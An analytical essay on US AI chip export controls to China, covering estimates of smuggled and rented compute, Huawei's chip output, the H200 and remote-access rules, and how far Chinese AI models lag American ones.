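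Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to about 530,000 by assuming that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, and got about 700,000. Some of the same cases went into both calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

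Two cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Excluding Megaspeed reduces the alleged total from about 280,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald also cites a press report that other companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, though these chips may overlap with the known cases.

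The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure on 12 November 2026. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for that market. The figure comes from the firm's own database of chip production and destinations, which it sells to subscribers.

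Converting gigawatts into chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. The servers in the Supermicro case needed a little over 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald, and Epoch AI counts them as about 80,000 chips with the compute of 141,000 H100s. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips with the compute of 2.1 million H100s, three times Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025.

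On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure and supported it with trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips, although the customs category also covers ordinary servers. The suspicious trade came to at least $11 billion in 2026. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) had found a smaller mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

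At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion buys about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, or roughly 0.9 gigawatts. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that chips were smuggled on a very large scale, but does not confirm the whole 1.5 gigawatts.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters built from them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could maintain them.

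### Rented chips

Remote access is probably the largest source of compute on ChinaTalk's list, and the least certain. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent any Nvidia chip in a foreign data centre if neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

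ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader disagreed, with good reason. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, so their distance from the developer hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

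The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) gives newer estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP expected China's total compute to reach 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with 24 per cent rented abroad and 22 per cent smuggled. If nothing had changed, the total would have grown to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and rented compute from 1 million to 2.8 million. By these estimates, nearly half of China's compute came from routes that the rules did not cover or that BIS failed to police.

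### Huawei's chips

Chinese designers supply about a third of China's compute, and Huawei accounts for nearly four-fifths of that share. But some of these chips were designed in China and made elsewhere. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million pieces of silicon, called dies, for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. The Ascend 910B contains one die and the 910C two, so the 1.25 million Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which TSMC could have made. Much of the apparent success of Chinese manufacturing may therefore be due to another failure to enforce the controls.

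McGuire compared Huawei's future output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips by their speed. He deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected.

| Year | Huawei chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's compute output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

The share falls while the number of chips grows fivefold, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and improves them faster. Without advanced foreign equipment, China's leading chip maker, SMIC, is stuck with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for the A100. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as fast as Huawei's, and the companies' published plans implied that the ratio would reach 17 by late 2027. According to congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Huawei's newest chip,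 the Ascend 950PR, still trails the H100 of 2022.

Later figures broadly confirm the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to figures from the research firm IDC, summarised in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year. At that pace it would ship 1.1 million for the year, close to the 1 million in McGuire's more moderate scenario.

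The main obstacle to making more Chinese chips is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis had predicted that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's processors, and Epoch AI finds that HBM limits production, even though Huawei supplements Chinese HBM with stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The export controls therefore limit how many chips Huawei can finish, through memory, as well as how fast each chip is, through equipment.

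### What China would have had without the controls

How much compute the controls withheld depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, which none of these counts directly measures. McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had acquired the same share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have had 4 to 5 million instead of 2.8 million. On this estimate, the controls withheld 30 to 44 per cent of China's potential compute, even after accounting for smuggling and rental.

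But Chinese companies might have bought less than that. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If the Chinese companies would have spent only an eighth of the combined total even without the controls, they would have had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the controls would have withheld nothing overall. McGuire attributes their low spending mainly to the lack of chips, and the growth of smuggling and rental supports his explanation, since companies went to great trouble to get more chips. The controls probably reduced Chinese companies' total compute substantially, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

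### From the H20 to the November rule

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20. Until then, China had been buying about 330,000 H20s a quarter, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 50,000 H100s. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to a *Financial Times* investigation. Epoch AI estimates that these were about 24,000 chips with the combined arithmetic speed of 44,000 H100s. For training, the black market was therefore nearly as large as the legal H20 trade had been, although some of the smuggling would have happened anyway. The smuggled chips had less total memory than 330,000 H20s, so the ban mainly reduced China's capacity for inference.

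The administration reversed the decision in July and later allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue. China then restricted H20 imports, so the looser American rules did little to restore the lost supply.

On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more and faster memory. BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026. President Trump had declined to allow the B30A, a reduced chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but the H200's memory is 20 per cent faster than the B30A's.

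McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home in a year until 2028 or 2029. To see the effect on the gap, take IFP's 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China and suppose that American companies have six times as much, or 27.6 million. Adding 3 million to the Chinese total reduces the gap to

27.6 / (4.6 + 3) ≈ 3.6 times

IFP adds that when factories are full, making H200s for China takes memory and manufacturing capacity from Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies. If each H200 displaced Blackwell chips with twice its compute, the American total would fall by 6 million, leaving a 2.8-fold gap.

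Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, which on the same assumptions narrows the gap from 6 times to 5.9 times. Megaspeed alone had bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips. So for most of 2026, smuggling and rental mattered far more than the H200 decision, which had caused most of the political argument.

BIS addressed rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began to require licences for advanced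 chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. A few days later, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted firms.

The limit is low for frontier training but still allows useful work. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on 760 H100s, but a developer with 760 H800s could repeat the full training of DeepSeek-V3 in five months. A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would suit inference and much of reinforcement learning but would not help much with a single pretraining run. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

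정 reports that, within the first week or so, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and the Chinese developer Moonshot forecast that losing foreign compute would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. IFP projects that ending foreign rental altogether would cut China's compute at the end of 2027 from 8.8 to 6.0 million H100-equivalents. Any compute gap with China, measured as a ratio, would then be about one and a half times as wide.

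### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and others who want to sell chips to China argue that if Chinese developers build their software around American chips, switching becomes more expensive every year and the United States gains leverage. They also argue that the sales pay for American research, and that refusing to sell gives Chinese chip makers customers whom Nvidia would otherwise have kept, along with the money and experience to improve. This reasoning does not depend on how much compute the controls withhold today.

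Recent shipment figures fit this account. Huawei shipped 86 per cent more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 per cent. The American Action Forum adds that controls raise American companies' costs and that suppliers from other countries can sell in their place when allied governments have looser rules.

Patel and colleagues make a narrower case for renting American chips to Chinese laboratories abroad. American companies earn the profits, and the United States can monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost instantly. The laboratories also publish methods and software that American start-ups use. This case is more persuasive than the one for selling chips outright, because a customer cannot stockpile rented chips. But the threat of a cutoff loses much of its value once a government carries it out. After the November rule,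 a Chinese company has good reason not to build its business on foreign data centres, even if a later administration allows it again.

The main reply is that China seeks self-reliance whatever the United States does. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) find that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology. China also restricted the H20 after Washington had agreed to its sale, which suggests the same. McGuire thought those restrictions were almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation is less convincing given how few H200s had been delivered by late 2026, although delays in American licensing may also have kept the number low.

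Chinese companies smuggle and rent Nvidia chips because they prefer them, so they do depend on Nvidia. But that dependence gives the United States less leverage than Huang expects if the Chinese government is willing to accept slower AI development to end it.

The claim about research funding also depends on market conditions. McGuire reports that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell to China, and it loses little revenue. It would lose more if demand fell. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) modelled broader controls that would separate the American chip industry from China, but a ban on AI chips alone would cost much less. Critics of the revenue-sharing policy, quoted by The Cipher Brief, warn instead that American companies will finance the Chinese AI capabilities meant to make them obsolete.

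### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies. Under the transactional policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it stops rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The report measures the gap between the two countries as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms.

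| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth of Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference by 2027. After that, the spread depends mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The range of 5 to 17 under strict enforcement looks much wider than the 3 to 5 under the transactional policy, partly because the gap is expressed as a ratio. As a share of the American total in 2030, China would have 6 or 20 per cent under strict enforcement and 20 or 33 per cent under the transactional policy, depending on domestic production. Fast domestic growth and the transactional policy each add about 14 percentage points, regardless of the other, so American policy and Chinese manufacturing matter about equally by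 2030.

If Huang's argument is right, strict enforcement could itself turn slow growth of Chinese chip production into fast growth. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 times, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. Strict enforcement would have given only a temporary lead, though that might still be valuable to those who expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years.

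Rhodium Group thinks the administration will most likely take a muddled course between the two policies, because it fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. Whether denial can speed up Chinese production that much depends largely on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Extra orders do not help Huawei finish more chips while it lacks HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that the shortage could hold it back through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese memory makers expand, but it expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years even then.

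## 2023–2026: the gap between American and Chinese models

According to counts published in 2026, American companies had between five and fourteen times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. If less compute means weaker models, or the same models later, China's best models should trail America's, and in most recent measurements they do, by three to ten months. It is much harder to say how much of that gap the chip controls caused.

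### The lag since 2023

An analyst can measure a Chinese model's capability lag by finding when an American model first scored as high. The table uses scores and dates from Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.5 | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 20 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
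| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.7 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |

The lag shrank from twenty months to one in little more than a year, after the controls of October 2022 began. This is not clear evidence that the policy failed, because Chinese developers had started late. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, both date from 2023, and a latecomer can make fast progress at first by repeating what others have shown to work. Chinese companies also still had the A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia sold them before October 2023.

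The lag grew again after R1. No Chinese model on the index in the rest of 2025 scored noticeably above Alibaba's July release of Qwen3, and by mid-December eight months had passed since OpenAI's o3 first beat that release's score.

These lags are approximate. Epoch AI's margin of error for the July Qwen3 model's score runs from 142.0 to 147.8, so the model could have been anywhere from six weeks to seven months behind.

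*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar calculation with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, comparing models with downloadable weights against the best closed models available to the public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. An estimate made on launch day therefore shows the follower's lag at its smallest.

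R1 was about a month behind on Epoch AI's index and 130 days behind on Raschka's. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, 130 days before R1. R1 scored four points above o1-preview on Epoch AI's index but evidently no higher than OpenAI's September models on Raschka's, so a small difference in scores changed the lag by about three months.

Most of the regular estimates compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open models of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The two comparisons give similar answers because the leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American. Some Chinese models were closed, but this made little difference in 2025, since Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored almost the same as its open model from July.

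### Public tests and private ones

American officials usually find a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models as one of its duties. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Like Ho and colleagues in 2025, it assumed an S-shaped curve, on which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

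*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated every θ and δ from the models' successes and failures, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro roughly equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as models released two months earlier.

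The individual scores help to explain the difference. V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six tests of mathematics, science and programming. It fell 33 to 39 points short on three tests that DeepSeek's report left out, which covered abstract puzzles, hacking challenges and rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train towards a well-known test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their data. Old tests also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 per cent on the three mathematics tests, which left little room for a wider gap.

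CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. I trust the figures from private tests more as a measure of general ability, though they are based on fewer tests.

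CAISI's later results show a shorter lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

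Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, and the newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 much weaker than the best models at hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

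Some reports give the gap in points or percentages, which do not convert neatly into time. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro eight points behind GPT-5.5 in the same week that CAISI put it eight months behind the frontier. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag it reports with eight index points, and compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart.

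All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. If Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some months before announcing it, the lag between the laboratories was longer than five months, unless Z.ai also held its model back.

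### What a compute gap should imply

The earlier formula for the lag behind a tenfold compute gap works for a gap of any size. If the follower always has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and equally good methods, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, then

lag = ln *R* / ln *G* years

Epoch AI estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year. Multiplying 4.5 by 6 gives *G* = 27. But many frontier models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so training compute may have grown more slowly. If it has grown 2.6-fold a year since GPT-3, and the older estimate of 2.7-fold annual algorithmic progress is used, *G* is only about 7. The table applies both values of *G* to the current compute gap and to Rhodium Group's projections.

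| Compute gap *R* | Where the figure comes from | Lag if *G* = 27 | Lag if *G* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lowest projection for 2030 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | Five American companies against all Chinese access, 2026 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 7 | Chinese firms can rent American chips, 2027 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 12 | Strict enforcement, 2027 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 17 | Highest projection for 2030 | 10 months | 17 months |

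These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they make the measured lags less surprising. A constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag, and when progress is fast, even a large ratio produces a lag of months. At the faster rate, the lowest and highest projections for 2030 differ by only six months.

The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in effective compute from the lag. If *G* is 27, a lag of three to eight months corresponds to a gap of 2.3 to 9 times, which overlaps with the chip counts. If *G* is 7, the gap is only 1.6 to 3.7 times, and Chinese laboratories would have done better than their chips predict. The measurements are therefore compatible with the fifth premise but do not test it strongly, because nobody knows *G* well enough.

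Some evidence supports the assumption that Chinese and American developers have equally good methods. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency because they include profit margins and discounts, but these prices do not suggest a large advantage for either country.

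Even a short lead can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. If progress speeds up, a follower that stays equally far behind in effective compute will trail by fewer months. A six-month lag when progress is fast may therefore be as large a gap in effective compute as a one-year lag when progress is slower.

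### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag without any transfer of chips. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The Alibaba model then solved 73 per cent of the problems on AIME, a school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with reinforcement learning, that model solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

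It is uncertain how much Chinese laboratories have taken from American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further that November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

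Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the charge, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 300 million tokens, about a fifty-thousandth of the text used to train V3. Good examples of reasoning are far more useful for training than ordinary web text, but so few are unlikely to account for all of a frontier model's abilities. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said that it did not add them deliberately.

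If distillation explains much of the short lag, the fifth premise is stronger than the lag suggests. In that case, the follower's abilities did take a great deal of compute, but an American company paid for part of it. This is less encouraging for the policy, because chip controls do little to stop a developer from querying a rival's model. Published methods help followers in much the same way.

### What would have happened without the controls

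The measured lag also reflects gaps in the restrictions. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would get 46 per cent of their compute from smuggled and rented chips in 2026. Without those chips, the compute gap would be about 1.9 times as wide, which by the formula would add two months to the lag at the faster rate of progress and four at the slower one.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect by early 2026. If Chinese companies would otherwise have had 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million, the controls widened the gap in computing power by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. That accounts for one to two months of lag at the faster rate and two to four at the slower one. If Chinese companies would not have bought more chips without the controls, the controls account for none of the lag. The calculation leaves out the experiments that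 a chip shortage prevents, so it could understate the effect over several years.

No one can observe how Chinese models would have developed without export controls, but American companies offer a partial comparison. Amazon and Meta are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, scored lower on Epoch AI's index than DeepSeek-R1, released that January. Plentiful chips evidently don't guarantee a leading model, so some of China's lag might have existed without controls.

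### What Chinese laboratories say about chips

Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained for years about limited access to chips. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said that China was perhaps two years behind the leading American companies and that the chip restrictions had hurt. That July Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who has also blamed the chip bans, estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute.

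The complaint had changed somewhat by January 2026, when several of these leaders spoke at a conference in Beijing. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening.

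Executives have a motive to blame chips for disappointing results, but these remarks fit badly with the Chinese government's message of self-reliance and are consistent with how hard Chinese companies have worked to get Nvidia hardware. They also suggest that the shortage mainly limits how many things a laboratory can do at once.

Moonshot forecast that the remote-access rule would at least double the time between its major models, which could increase the average lag behind the frontier. The lag grows each day between releases, so doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add about three months to the average, even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before.

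### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the few forecasts specific enough to check, forecasters tended to underrate Chinese models and overrate Chinese hardware. Tsai's estimate of a two-year lag was fair for late 2023, but on Epoch AI's index the lag had fallen to 14 months by May 2024 and to four months by September. Eric Schmidt said that May that the United States was two or three years ahead.

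CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* overestimated China's hardware. It projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's later estimates for the same types of chip are a third lower.

| Chips | CSIS projection | ChinaTalk's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 237,000 |
| H20 and similar | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
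| Huawei Ascend | 1.9 million | 1.25 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 3.0 million |

CSIS also thought that China could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But in 2026 Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the compute of the largest American data centre. China may have been able to concentrate more of its chips in one place than it did, or it may have hidden some of them, as CSIS expected it to try to do.

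CSIS relayed reports that Huawei aimed to use its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for production by 2026 and in volume by 2027. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese prototype could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip, and that officials hoped for one in 2028. At the end of November 2026, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) still called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck, so Huawei seems to have missed its 2026 target.

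Claims about when the controls would seriously affect China are harder to judge because their dates have not arrived. Amodei's forecast that the most capable AI would need millions of chips extends to 2027, and CSIS expected China's patchwork of chips to become inadequate by 2030. Gupta and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the controls were futile, which was too strong given the shortages Chinese laboratories have since reported.

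### Forecasts to the end of 2027

Several forecasters expect the lag to grow. Tao relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts against distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lag of up to nine months. The formula happens to give the same figure for a twelvefold compute gap at the faster rate of progress. Nine months would be much longer than the three that Raschka measured but only slightly longer than CAISI's eight, so anyone who wants to test the forecast should choose a measure now.

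Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by continuing to train their models on user feedback. It treats the long-term outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. A chip shortage limits both revenue and feedback by limiting how many customers a company can serve.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), however, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. Using METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, it puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla supports open software, and differences between two short trends often disappear,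 but its figures are a reason not to treat a widening gap as certain.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that hardware controls alone will largely fail to slow China. It points to smuggling, methods that need less compute, and the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy rather than building the best model first. The smuggling is well documented. The argument about methods is weaker, because an American lab with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek, its main example, also relied on advanced chips more than Chatham House implies, since it trained V3 on H800s.

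Chatham House would keep export controls but add limits on training compute, checks on who uses cloud services and restrictions on what users can ask a model to do. Most of these measures still depend on control over compute, so it objects more to relying on controls over chip sales than to restricting compute. Restricting what users can ask would also make distillation harder, which a ban on chip exports cannot do. None of these measures would work on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro once its weights are public and its users have their own chips.
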